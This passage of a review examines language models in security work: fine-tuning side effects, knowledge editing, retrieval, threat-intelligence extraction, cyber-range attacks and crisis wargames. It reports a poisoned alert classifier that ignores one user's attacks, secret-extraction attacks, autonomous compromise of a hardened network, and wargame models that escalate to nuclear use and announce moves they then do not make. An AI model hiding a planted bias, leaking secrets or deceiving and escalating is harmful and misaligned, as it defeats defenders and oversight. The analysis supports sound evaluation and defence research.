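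They then trained adapters on between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts. The model learned nearly all of them, including 98 per cent of the largest set. They also gave it two outside tests: the exam-style MMLU and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. These are the results without any extra training data:

| New facts | MMLU | TruthfulQA, choosing the one true answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 38.2% |
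| 1 | 68.2% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 50 | 66.0% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| 500 | 64.9% | 29.0% |
| 3,000 | 57.9% | 29.4% |

Training on ten facts lowered the MMLU score more than training on 100 did, so the number of facts alone does not determine the damage. Pletenev and colleagues found that very small training sets could make the model repeat a few answers. After the model learned ten facts, its most common answer across all the questions was the French town of Alençon, which appeared 9,393 times. The original model's most common answer, "Animalia", appeared 661 times.

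Adding the ten new facts also turned 111 unknown facts into highly known ones, but 409 highly known facts, about 15 per cent of the total, became unknown. Some of the gains were on questions that the original model had refused to answer.

The original model refused 3,189 questions, or about 15 per cent. After learning a single new fact it refused 758, and after ten it refused none. Asked where a man named John Bigger had died, the original model replied that it could not verify this, while a fine-tuned version wrongly answered "London". Pletenev and colleagues describe the fine-tuned models as more confident, but they counted refusals and did not measure stated confidence. The refusals probably fell because every training question came with an answer, so the data had no examples of declining. A security team would want the model to keep declining when someone asks about an unfamiliar product.

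Adding known facts to the training data generally gave the best balance of gains and losses on the researchers' own questions. But with ten known facts for each of the 3,000 new ones, the model learned only 48 per cent of the new facts. With ten paraphrases of each new fact, it learned 99 per cent, but its MMLU score fell to 44.1 per cent. TruthfulQA scores were usually better with paraphrases than without.

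The results come mainly from one model and one training recipe, so they don't establish how many facts can be safely added to other models, although a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model showed a similar drop on TruthfulQA. The results also show that a team can confirm a model has learned every new fact and still miss serious damage elsewhere.

### One text and unrelated answers

Training a model on even a single text can affect its answers on unrelated topics. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models separately on each of 1,320 short texts, many of them absurd. After learning a text that linked joy to the colour vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" to describe polluted water, sand and human skin.

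Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it as

priming score = average of (probability of the word after training / probability before)

The average includes openings unrelated to the text, such as "The color of polluted water is". Because the score is a ratio, a word whose probability rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 scores 100 but remains rare. Priming was much weaker across themes, for example when the text was about a colour and the question was about a country.

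Priming was partly predictable. It was common when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in 1,000 in the new text, and slight when the word was less surprising. Three presentations of a text, spread among ordinary training data, were enough to produce this pattern. The relationship was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

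Sun and colleagues also found two ways to reduce priming without losing the new fact. One rewrites the text so that intermediate statements lead up to the surprising word, which cut the median priming score by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by 50 per cent in two other models. The other discards the largest 8 per cent of the parameter changes, which cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96 per cent, but they could not explain why it works. All the models are old, so these results are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in current systems.

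### Whether an edit reaches its consequences

Knowledge editing is meant to avoid such side effects. Researchers judge an edit by four kinds of question, which for FileGate might be these:

| What the question tests | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The edit itself | What is the last vulnerable version of FileGate? | 4.5 |
| Rewording | Up to which FileGate release does the flaw occur? | 4.5 |
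| Unrelated knowledge | What is the last vulnerable version of FilePort? | 4.8, as before |
| Consequences | Does a server running FileGate 4.4 need a patch? | Yes |

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that the leading editing methods of its time often failed to update related facts when they changed a fact in a model. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports a similar problem. Most edits took hold, but accuracy was much lower on questions that required several steps of reasoning from the edited fact, especially in weaker models. The study includes models as old as GPT-2, so the strongest current models may do better.

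The usual tests are less informative for reasoning models, because a model can reach the right final answer without using the edit. *CRANE* (2026) studied models that reason about both images and text, and found three kinds of failure that standard scores miss because the scores ignore the chain of thought. Its own tests use another model to read the whole chain and check, among other things, whether the reasoning includes the necessary intermediate facts. Even these tests give only partial evidence of how the edited model reached its answer, because a chain of thought can be unfaithful.

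Better training can narrow the gap between repeating an edited fact and reasoning with it. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trains a model to reason with edited facts. It reports better results than earlier methods on reworded and multi-step questions, and accuracy above 80 per cent on facts taken from ordinary prose. Models' failure to work out the consequences of an edited fact is therefore partly a fault of earlier editing methods.

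### Many edits in succession

A model that tracks software flaws would need thousands of edits, and each acts on parameters that the previous ones have already changed. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation of why the damage grows. A network's internal activity varies strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others. They measure the effect of an edit in each direction as

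relative change = size of the shift caused by the edit / usual size of activity in that direction

A shift of 0.01 hardly matters where activity is usually around 10, but it is ten times the usual level where activity is around 0.001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction in a layer was often tens of millions of times stronger than the weakest. The shift from a single edit could exceed the usual level of activity in many directions. Shifts from successive edits add up, and they may not cancel out.

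Ren and colleagues attribute the fragility to "dimensional collapse", meaning that the activity occupies fewer dimensions than the network provides. The term is rather strong for their measurements, since activity in most of the layers they list effectively used more than three quarters of the available dimensions. They also don't assume that the weak directions carry important knowledge. A large relative change could therefore plausibly cause damage, but experiments are needed to show whether it harms the model's answers.

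The experiments included reasoning models and varied the number of edits and the complexity of the facts. Editing the parameters consistently damaged the models' core abilities, and a simple retrieval system did better than every parameter-editing method in all the conditions tested. This is a strong argument for storing facts that change every week in documents rather than in the model's parameters.

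### An alert classifier with a hidden bias

Interference can also be deliberate. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, studied models that classify security alerts as malicious or harmless. They compared the original models with cleanly fine-tuned versions and with compromised versions biased in favour of one user, "Alice".

| Model | Overall accuracy | Alice's malicious alerts judged harmless |
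|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, clean fine-tuning | 96% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, compromised | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, clean fine-tuning | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B, compromised | 82.7% | 100% |

A team that compared only overall accuracy would see more than a fourfold improvement over the original and might install a model that ignored every attack from Alice's account. Even the clean Qwen3 model, which nobody had tried to bias, missed 71 per cent of these attacks.

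However, the compromised models may have called every alert harmless. About 85 per cent of the ordinary alerts were harmless, so a program that did this would have scored about as well as they did. Both compromised models scored 82.7 per cent and the original Qwen3 scored 17.3 per cent. These scores add up to 100, as one would expect if the original had flagged every alert and the compromised models had flagged none. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how many attacks from other users the compromised models caught, so the experiment does not establish that the bias was limited to Alice.

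In either case, overall accuracy hid the problem. A separate count of missed attacks would reveal that a model has stopped flagging attacks altogether, but finding a bias limited to one user would require tests on attacks from that user's account. The alerts were synthetic and very simple, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but does not measure how often it would occur in a real network.

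### The case for continual training

*The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity* (Garg, 2025) nevertheless recommends training security models regularly. Garg, a researcher at the security company Averlon, prefers to train on advisories and other running text instead of labelled answers. The method is LoRA, with a separate model for each group of tasks and updates every month or quarter.

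The main argument for training is that it handles noisy and false information better than retrieval. Attackers may publish fake advisories, and a retrieval system may pass one straight to the model as relevant evidence. Garg argues that when a model is trained on thousands of documents, one false claim that the rest contradict will hardly change its parameters. Training could also teach the model how different organisations rate the severity of flaws, so that it can interpret their disagreements.

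Garg adds that training a model on its own answers can make it more consistent. When attackers can't reach a flaw from the internet, an agent might lower the flaw's severity rating in 80 per cent of cases but not in the other 20. Training on all these answers would make the agent lower the rating every time. If lowering it is wrong, however, the training also removes the disagreement between runs that might have alerted an analyst.

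These recommendations come from experience with working systems, which Garg calls subjective, and the paper contains no experiments. Part of the argument fits Dang and colleagues' finding that a mixture of old and new facts did less harm than new facts alone. But they also found that training on raw text does not prevent interference. When they continued pretraining on questions and answers with unknown birth years, accuracy on known birth years was 13.0 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent when all the facts were known. Every fact in one category of that data was new, so a varied collection of documents might do less damage.

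The claim that training filters out rare falsehoods is harder to defend. Sun and colleagues saw priming after three presentations of a text. Karlsen and Eilertsen cite a study that found the number of planted documents needed for an attack stays nearly constant as the clean data grows. A filter against rare claims would also hinder the FileGate correction, because the first accurate advisory is a single document that contradicts hundreds of older ones. Training can't both filter out such outliers and learn this advisory promptly unless someone tells the system which source to trust.

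### When retrieval fails

With retrieval, the team only has to add the new FileGate advisory to its document collection. The team can delete the advisory if it proves wrong, and an analyst can see which document the model received. However, every question requires a search and a longer input.

The search may miss the right document. In Garg's example, the question is which Red Hat updates fixed the Log4Shell flaw in JBoss, a server program. A search might overlook the fix because the advisory has a different heading. In the FileGate example, a model that received no advisory would probably fall back on version 4.2, and its answer might look just as certain.

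Retrieving more documents reduces the risk of missing a relevant one but brings in more irrelevant text. According to Garg, accuracy often levels off or declines as the number of passages grows, and most retrieval systems favour finding every relevant passage over excluding irrelevant ones. A knowledge graph, which stores explicit links between products, versions and flaws, can restrict the search to advisories for FileGate and exclude those for FilePort. If the team can't ensure that the retrieved documents are relevant, Garg recommends review by a human expert.

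A document may also conflict with what the model learned in training. Pletenev and colleagues cite research showing that models tend to rely more on supplied documents than on their own knowledge. This helps when the document corrects the model but does harm when the document is outdated or false and the model was right. They also cite evidence that closely related but irrelevant text easily distracts models.

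*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) describes how models fail at multi-step reasoning with conflicting knowledge. A model might quote version 4.5 correctly from the advisory, then several steps later clear a server running 4.4 because it has reverted to the old version number. The team should therefore ask the model about the consequences of a document after adding it, just as it would after an edit.

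### Old test results after an update

Karlsen and Eilertsen describe a scenario in which a team protecting critical infrastructure tests a model for several months and finds that it misses almost no attacks. The team then replaces it with a fine-tuned version that scores better on a public benchmark. The team trusts the new version because of the earlier tests, even though those tests were run on the original model and fine-tuning has changed its parameters.

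Old test cases are still useful because the team can rerun them to look for changed answers. If none of 300 independent cases changes, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the rate of changed answers for cases of that kind. But interference often affects a small group of similar facts. Suppose 2 per cent of questions concern products like FileGate, and the update breaks one in five of those answers. With 300 random questions, the team would find no broken answers about 30 per cent of the time, but with 30 questions about such products, it would find at least one 99.9 per cent of the time.

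The experiments suggest testing more than the new fact and its consequences. The team can also test other products whose advisories use similar wording, and invented products about which the model should decline to answer. It needs some unrelated questions too, because the model in the LoRA study also got worse at general exam questions. If only the document collection has changed, the team can concentrate on questions for which the search now returns different documents.

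Retesting protects much less against a planted bias. If one alert in 5,000 comes from the favoured user, a random test of 300 alerts has only about a 6 per cent chance of including any from that account. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 15,000 alerts, and an alert found this way would probably be harmless. For a fine-tuned model from an outside supplier, the team therefore also needs to know who trained it and on what data.

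## Tests on security tasks and simulated crises

Researchers have also tested language models on security work itself, including reading threat reports, looking for flaws in code, breaking into simulated networks, judging the credibility of sources and playing governments in invented crises. The results range from poor to perfect, partly because the models differ in age and partly because the tasks differ. It is immediately clear whether a break-in has worked, but a missed intrusion or a bad estimate may never be discovered.

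### Reading threat reports

Cyber threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, by what means and through which flaws. Much of it reaches defenders as long written reports, which someone has to turn into database entries: the name of the attacking group, the start of its campaign, the flaws it used and its way in. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave this job to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. They used 350 real reports with an average length of 3,009 words. One of their measures was

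precision = correct items extracted / all items extracted

Precision was 0.76, so about one in four extracted items was wrong. Earlier studies reported precision of 0.83 to 0.89, but on inputs that averaged between 18 and 106 words.

A full report is harder partly because much of it is about other things, such as other groups that used the same method or older campaigns by the same group, which the model has to leave out. In one report on the group APT37, some of the text suggests that the attackers got in through a link in a deceptive email, while other text makes it seem unknown how they got in. A human reader can tell from the context that the link is the right answer. In another example, a model extracted every item correctly from a single paragraph, but when given the whole report, it returned more than one group and more than one start date, although there was only one of each.

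The comparison with earlier studies suggests that scores on single sentences are a poor guide to performance on whole reports, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because those studies used different texts and models and sometimes looked for different things. The test may have been easier than real work. The reports covered groups known by 2020, so the models' training data probably included many of the facts, and Mezzi and colleagues deliberately left out attackers who try to deceive the model. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the figure of 0.76 should not be applied to those of late 2026.

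Mezzi and colleagues also examined whether the models were consistent. Consistency matters because an analyst who asks twice which flaw a report describes may get two different answers and patch the wrong one first. The researchers drew repeated samples from the results, recorded the range of the average score from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and concluded that the models were inconsistent. This range can understate the problem, because a change from right to wrong on one report may cancel out a change from wrong to right on another.

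Their third question was whether a model's confidence means anything. If nobody can check every item, software may keep those with high confidence and discard the rest. The confidence comes from the probabilities that the model gives its own tokens, and this filter works only if the model is calibrated:

P(answer is right, given confidence p) = p

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 in each of 100 answers and 76 are right. The gap of 0.14 is its calibration error for that group, and the expected calibration error averages such gaps over all levels of confidence. Mezzi and colleagues found the models overconfident. Software that relied on that confidence could attribute a campaign to the wrong group. Underconfidence would instead lead the software to discard a correctly identified flaw, leaving it unfixed. Adding worked examples to the prompt or fine-tuning the models only partly improved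 the results.

They used a second measure, the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They treat zero as perfect calibration on both measures, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.21. A high Brier score alone therefore doesn't prove that a model is overconfident.

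Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, attribute failures mainly to the evidence, which changes quickly and is scattered across many unequal sources, while most studies blame general model faults such as hallucination. They had people help sort the failures into types instead of leaving this to another model, then tested their explanations by intervening on the supposed causes. Fixes aimed at particular causes reduced the failure rate significantly. This fits the APT37 example, where the report contained all the facts and the model had to decide which of them applied. It also suggests that a team can benefit from tidying its sources, whichever model it uses.

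### Flaws in code

SECURE, a 2024 benchmark by Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, used six sets of questions about industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and utilities, to test how well seven models could extract facts, understand them and reason from them. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, by Ullah, Han and colleagues, introduced another 2024 benchmark, SecLLMHolmes, which tested whether eight models could identify vulnerable code and explain why it was vulnerable, in 228 scenarios. Answers varied between runs, and the explanations were often wrong. Renaming functions or variables, or adding library functions, could make even GPT-4 and PaLM 2 answer wrongly in 17 to 26 per cent of cases.

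All these models are now several generations old, so the scores are of historical interest. Newer models have drawn attention mostly for their results on tests of attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges built on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scored 100 per cent on the ExploitBench test, but only 39.0 per cent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt using vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

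The 61-point gap has at least two possible causes. The model's training data may have included the older vulnerabilities, or the new ones may be harder. Either way, the lower score is the better guide to how the model would handle a newly discovered flaw. Even that score is a large advance on the models of 2024, but the test measures something different from SecLLMHolmes. Exploiting one flaw in a program does not show that a model would find all the others or correctly identify safe code.

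### A hardened network

The clearest demonstration of capability came in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range, a simulated company network on which a model can attack without harming anyone. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest. Two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

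| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model. Excluding that run therefore does not inflate the result.

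AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many of the practices that experts recommend. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete a much easier range, a small and weakly defended network. AISI's chief executive had expected Zero Energy to hold out much longer.

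The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The median time was more than 15 hours, so an alert security team would have had a long time to notice the intruder, but the test does not show how often it would have done so.

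The result still does not look like a fluke, because the range was new, so the models could not have memorised a solution, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But the evidence covers a single network. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, 12 successes in 12 independent runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent on that network, and they set no limit on the failure rate on other networks. Even a model that fails most of the time is useful to an attacker who can try again.

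### Attack succeeds openly, defence fails silently

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He argued that attackers get a clear signal of success, such as an exploit working or malicious software contacting its operator, and that automated tools handle such signals well, but that defensive work often has no state that a program could recognise as success.

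A model that is often wrong can be more useful to an attacker than a much more accurate model is to a defender. For example, a model that broke into a network on one attempt in five would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and the attacker could see which attempt worked. A model that detected nine intrusions in ten would still have a 65 per cent chance of missing at least one of ten independent intrusions, and the defender could not see which.

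A successful exploit also provides independent confirmation that the attack works. The absence of an alarm doesn't confirm that a network is safe, because a missed intruder doesn't trigger one either. A team could make the defending model more sensitive, but when attacks are rare, this quickly produces far more false alarms than real ones.

Security monitoring can fail without anyone noticing, as an exercise that involved no language model shows. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the American cybersecurity agency CISA ran the same mock attack against two organisations at once. One security team disconnected every infected computer it found within 20 minutes, and the fastest within two. The other team never responded, because thousands of false alarms had buried the real ones. The testers read that team's email to find out whether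 anyone had noticed the attack. Without the exercise, the team would have had no reason to suspect its monitoring had failed.

Planted intrusions like these are the best way to measure how many attacks a model misses, because the testers know the right answer. But they cover only the attacks the testers thought of, so they could miss a planted bias like the one in favour of Alice's account.

Defensive errors can also do damage. An attacker may lose nothing when an attack fails, but a defender acts on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person must weigh each action and answer for it, and that organisations should start with low-risk uses such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts. Mezzi and colleagues found about one item in four wrong on a similar task, so this use is low-risk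 only if analysts check the summary against its sources before acting on it.

### Faults in the research

Published studies of how well models perform on such tasks have problems of their own. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for nine pitfalls in research on language models and security. They ran a keyword search of papers published in 2023 and 2024 at four leading security conferences and four leading software engineering conferences. From more than 1,000 candidates, they selected 72 whose main contribution depended on a language model. Some used models for security tasks, while others studied attacks on the models.

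Two of the 15 reviewers assessed each paper independently, then discussed their differences. The table counts every paper in which they judged a pitfall fully, partly or probably present.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't identify the exact version of the model | 62 |
| Data leakage | The model may have trained on the test cases | 47 |
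| Surrogate fallacy | The paper extends its findings to models it didn't test | 34 |
| Context truncation | Long inputs don't fit, so the model sees only part of them | 24 |
| Prompt sensitivity | The results rest on one fixed or vague prompt | 23 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 22 |
| Data poisoning | Nobody checks text from the internet for planted content | 20 |
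| Inaccurate labels | A model labels the data and nobody validates the labels | 15 |
| Model collapse | Training uses text that language models wrote | At least 10 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7 per cent of the cases that the reviewers found. The problem may be less serious than it sounds. The most common pitfall, model ambiguity, makes a result hard to repeat but doesn't make it wrong. Of the 47 cases of data leakage, 27 are only probable, typically because the test data was online before the model's training ended. The reviewers' initial judgments also agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

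Evertz and colleagues then ran case studies to measure the harm the pitfalls can do. In the first, they repeated a published method for detecting hateful posts. The original paper named its model only as "GPT-4", so they tried different versions. One version found 82 per cent of the hateful posts. Another found only 41 per cent, although a higher share of the posts it flagged were hateful. A security team that copied a method from such a paper could therefore miss half of what it expected to catch, even if it made no mistakes.

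Resistance to attack also varied between versions. The researchers gave each model a secret and tried 1,000 times to extract it. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the secret in 4.6 per cent of the attempts and another in 16.1 per cent. Open models come in compressed forms that store each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. One build of CodeLlama-7B revealed the secret in 19 per cent of the attempts when uncompressed and in 58 to 70 per cent at every level of compression. But a build of Llama 2 was less likely to reveal the secret in its most compressed form than uncompressed. An agency that runs a compressed model on its own hardware therefore can't rely on a security test of the original, even if both have the same name.

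To test the effect of data leakage, the researchers fine-tuned a small code model to recognise vulnerable functions and added part of the test set to its training data. They measured F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of vulnerable functions the model finds). Leaking a fifth of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they leaked more. A gain of that size is enough to make a mediocre method look better than its rivals. However, the model trained on the leaked cases ten times in a short fine-tuning run, which is far heavier exposure than a few copies among trillions of training tokens.

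They also looked for leakage in seven existing models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found none. They gave each model half of a code change's description, or half of a function, from a well-known collection of vulnerabilities and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of the 100 descriptions or 100 functions, even approximately. This does not rule out leakage, because a model can benefit from having seen a text without being able to recite it, but it is a reason not to assume that every public test is contaminated.

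The case study on truncation is the most directly relevant to vulnerability detection. Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model that could read no more than 512 tokens. About half of the vulnerable functions in three standard collections are longer than that, so the faulty line may have been cut from the model's input. Evertz and colleagues did not measure how much truncation lowered the papers' scores. Current models can read whole programs, so the problem mainly affects what one can learn from older results.

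In the last case study, a model with half a billion parameters trained for ten generations on code that the previous generation had written. The code became steadily less predictable to the original model, and more variable. The study did not test whether the code also became less secure.

The case studies show that each fault can change a result substantially, but they don't show how much the results of the 72 papers would change if someone corrected the faults. Evertz and colleagues call the measured effects illustrative lower bounds. "Illustrative" is fair, but "lower bounds" is hard to justify because the experiments used so much leakage.

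Another pitfall they describe gives reason to doubt high scores. Earlier researchers had found that models trained to detect vulnerabilities could not distinguish a vulnerable function from its repaired version. The models still reached top scores on benchmarks, even when the researchers destroyed the structure of the code. The models had apparently learned what vulnerable functions in the collection tend to look like rather than what makes them vulnerable. Testing models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions would expose this, in the same way as the families of related questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

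### Whether a source is still reliable

Intelligence analysts have to notice when a source's reliability changes. An informant who has been right for months may lose access or start working for the other side. In *Developing a Framework to Evaluate Credibility Tracking in Large Language Models*, Chandrasekaran, Zaroukian and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version of this problem for the US Army Research Laboratory. They gave BLOOM, a language model from 2022, a 30-day record of an invented weather forecaster. Each entry gave the forecast and whether it was correct. The model then had to write the entry for day 31.

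The records followed six patterns. In three the forecaster's record kept the same pattern throughout, and in the others it changed on day 16. In one, for example, every forecast was correct for 15 days and every forecast was wrong for the next 15. The researchers ran each pattern 20 times and assumed that a person would continue the most recent pattern. Their error score for each pattern was

error = |share correct in the model's entries − share correct in days 16 to 30| / largest possible difference

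If the forecaster had been right on half of the recent days and the model wrote "correct" in 85 per cent of its entries, the error was 35/50, or 0.7. The final score averages the six patterns, so 0 is best. Small changes to the prompt had these effects:

| Prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.36 |
| Original wording, run again | 0.44 |
| What the forecaster "likely" said | 0.28 |
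| What the forecaster "probably" said | 0.33 |
| What the forecaster "most likely" said | 0.75 |
| Four possible answers in a fixed order | 0.60 |
| Four possible answers in random order | 0.45 |
| A second forecaster, always wrong, added to the record | 0.59 |

Adding "likely" lowered the error by 0.08, but rerunning the original prompt raised it by the same amount, so the study doesn't establish that "likely" helps. With only 20 runs, chance has a large effect. On a pattern where half the forecasts were right, a model that wrote "correct" with a probability of exactly one half would still get an average error of about 0.18.

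The effect of "most likely" is too large to be due to chance. With that wording, in every run of every pattern, BLOOM wrote that the forecaster was correct. Part of the high error comes from the scoring. If a source is right two thirds of the time, "correct" is the most likely outcome each day, so a model that always gives that answer is following the instruction. But the same answer is unjustified under any reading of the instruction when the forecaster has just been wrong for 15 days in a row.

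The model also made an odd inference from one subject to another. When the researchers asked whether the forecaster would correctly name the winner of a baseball game, the model predicted success only if all of the forecaster's weather forecasts had been correct.

BLOOM is far too old to indicate how well current models track a source. The researchers also note that a model could get a perfect score by ignoring the first 15 days, without detecting any change. Nobody tested whether people continue the latest pattern. The study is more useful as a design that an agency could copy with a current model, many more runs and its own archive of sources that later proved unreliable.

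### Models in invented crises

Advising on what to do in an international crisis is the hardest security task to check. Researchers study it with wargames, in which players act as governments or military staffs and choose actions in an invented situation.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which language models ran eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. In each game, the same model ran all eight countries. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences of those actions. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran each model ten times from each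 of three starting points: a calm situation, an invasion and a cyberattack.

All five models escalated at some point, often in ways that were hard to predict, and tended to build up their arms. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose to about two and a half times its initial level even in the scenario that started calmly. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from GPT-4-Base, whose stated reasons were sometimes no more than that it had the weapons and should use them. GPT-4-Base lacked the later training, and no sensible agency would deploy a model without it, so its behaviour is better evidence of the training's value than of how products on sale behave. The escalation score also depends on weights that the researchers chose, with a nuclear strike counting far more than an arms purchase.

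An escalation score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, because people escalate too. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models with human experts in *Human vs. Machine*. In their wargame, teams drawn from 214 national security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, received the same material and had to produce a team's decisions.

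Overall, the models' choices agreed considerably with the experts'. They differed on particular actions, where the models could be more aggressive, and the differences depended on the model and on whether it decided directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players. These discussions were poor, and the players hardly ever disagreed. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result. This is a serious weakness if a staff wants a model to play an adversary, because the exercise is meant to confront them with someone who thinks differently. It also means that a model could broadly agree with the experts as a group and still be unable to represent any particular one of them.

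These games made players choose from a list, but a commander's staff would more likely ask an open question and read the reply. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for advice in their own words and compared repeated answers to the same question. Their measure of inconsistency is based on BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning. They first confirmed that paraphrasing a text affects the measure much less than changing its content does.

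All five models gave advice that differed in substance between runs, and some pairs of answers had almost nothing in common. This was still true when the researchers removed the names of the countries. When the software always picked the most probable token, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning still produced different advice. For most of the models, rewording caused more variation than random sampling did.

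Different recommendations can all be sound. One good officer may propose a blockade and another a negotiation, and a commander may want to hear both. The measure doesn't distinguish this from a case in which a single word changes the model's advice from restraint to attack. But a user who sees only one answer will assume the model gives that advice consistently.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, announced what it would do and then chose its actual move, which could differ from the announcement. To simulate accidents, some moves had more severe effects than the player intended. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

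At least one player used a tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model ever surrendered or fully gave way to its opponent, however badly it was losing. Payne found that the models reasoned in sophisticated ways about deception, reputation and the opponent's intentions. These more capable models evidently still tended to escalate, as models had in 2024, although the two games differ too much for a direct comparison.

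The effect of deadlines may be the most instructive result. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end and lost them. When it had to win by a certain turn, it became far more aggressive and won three quarters of its games. An agency that had tested it only without deadlines would have judged it cautious. The 21 games were divided among three models and two kinds of ending, so each figure rests on only a handful of games, but the change was large. The models' written reasoning may help explain it, though such reasoning may not reflect what determined an answer.

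### What institutions change

Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Ian Reynolds, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, object to drawing general conclusions from such games. They argue that the results depend on which institution uses a model and how well the model is adapted to the task. A general-purpose model playing a head of state alone differs from a tool that a military staff uses with its own doctrine, documents and review procedures.

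The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), which they wrote with colleagues, supports part of this. It tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All the models also treated countries differently, often recommending less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. If the choice of model matters this much, "language models escalate" is too broad a conclusion. Deadlines also changed how GPT-5.2 behaved in Payne's games, which is further evidence against that conclusion.

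Given this objection, the published games are weak evidence about whether an adapted model is safe or unsafe, so its users need to run their own tests. Adaptation also brings risks. Fine-tuning a model on doctrine can damage its earlier knowledge, and a model that has learned to follow a staff's assumptions may be less likely to challenge them. Institutional review helps only if the reviewers can recognise bad advice, and in a crisis they have little time and no independent check on that advice.

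### From a game to a commander

Even a perfectly designed game could not establish how often a model's advice is wrong, because there is no agreed correct response to a crisis. Escalation is not always a mistake, since a government that never escalated would deter nobody. The share of games that end in violence is therefore not an error rate. Comparing models with experts avoids some of this difficulty, but the 214 experts were also playing a game, and people who know that nobody will die may take risks they would refuse in office.

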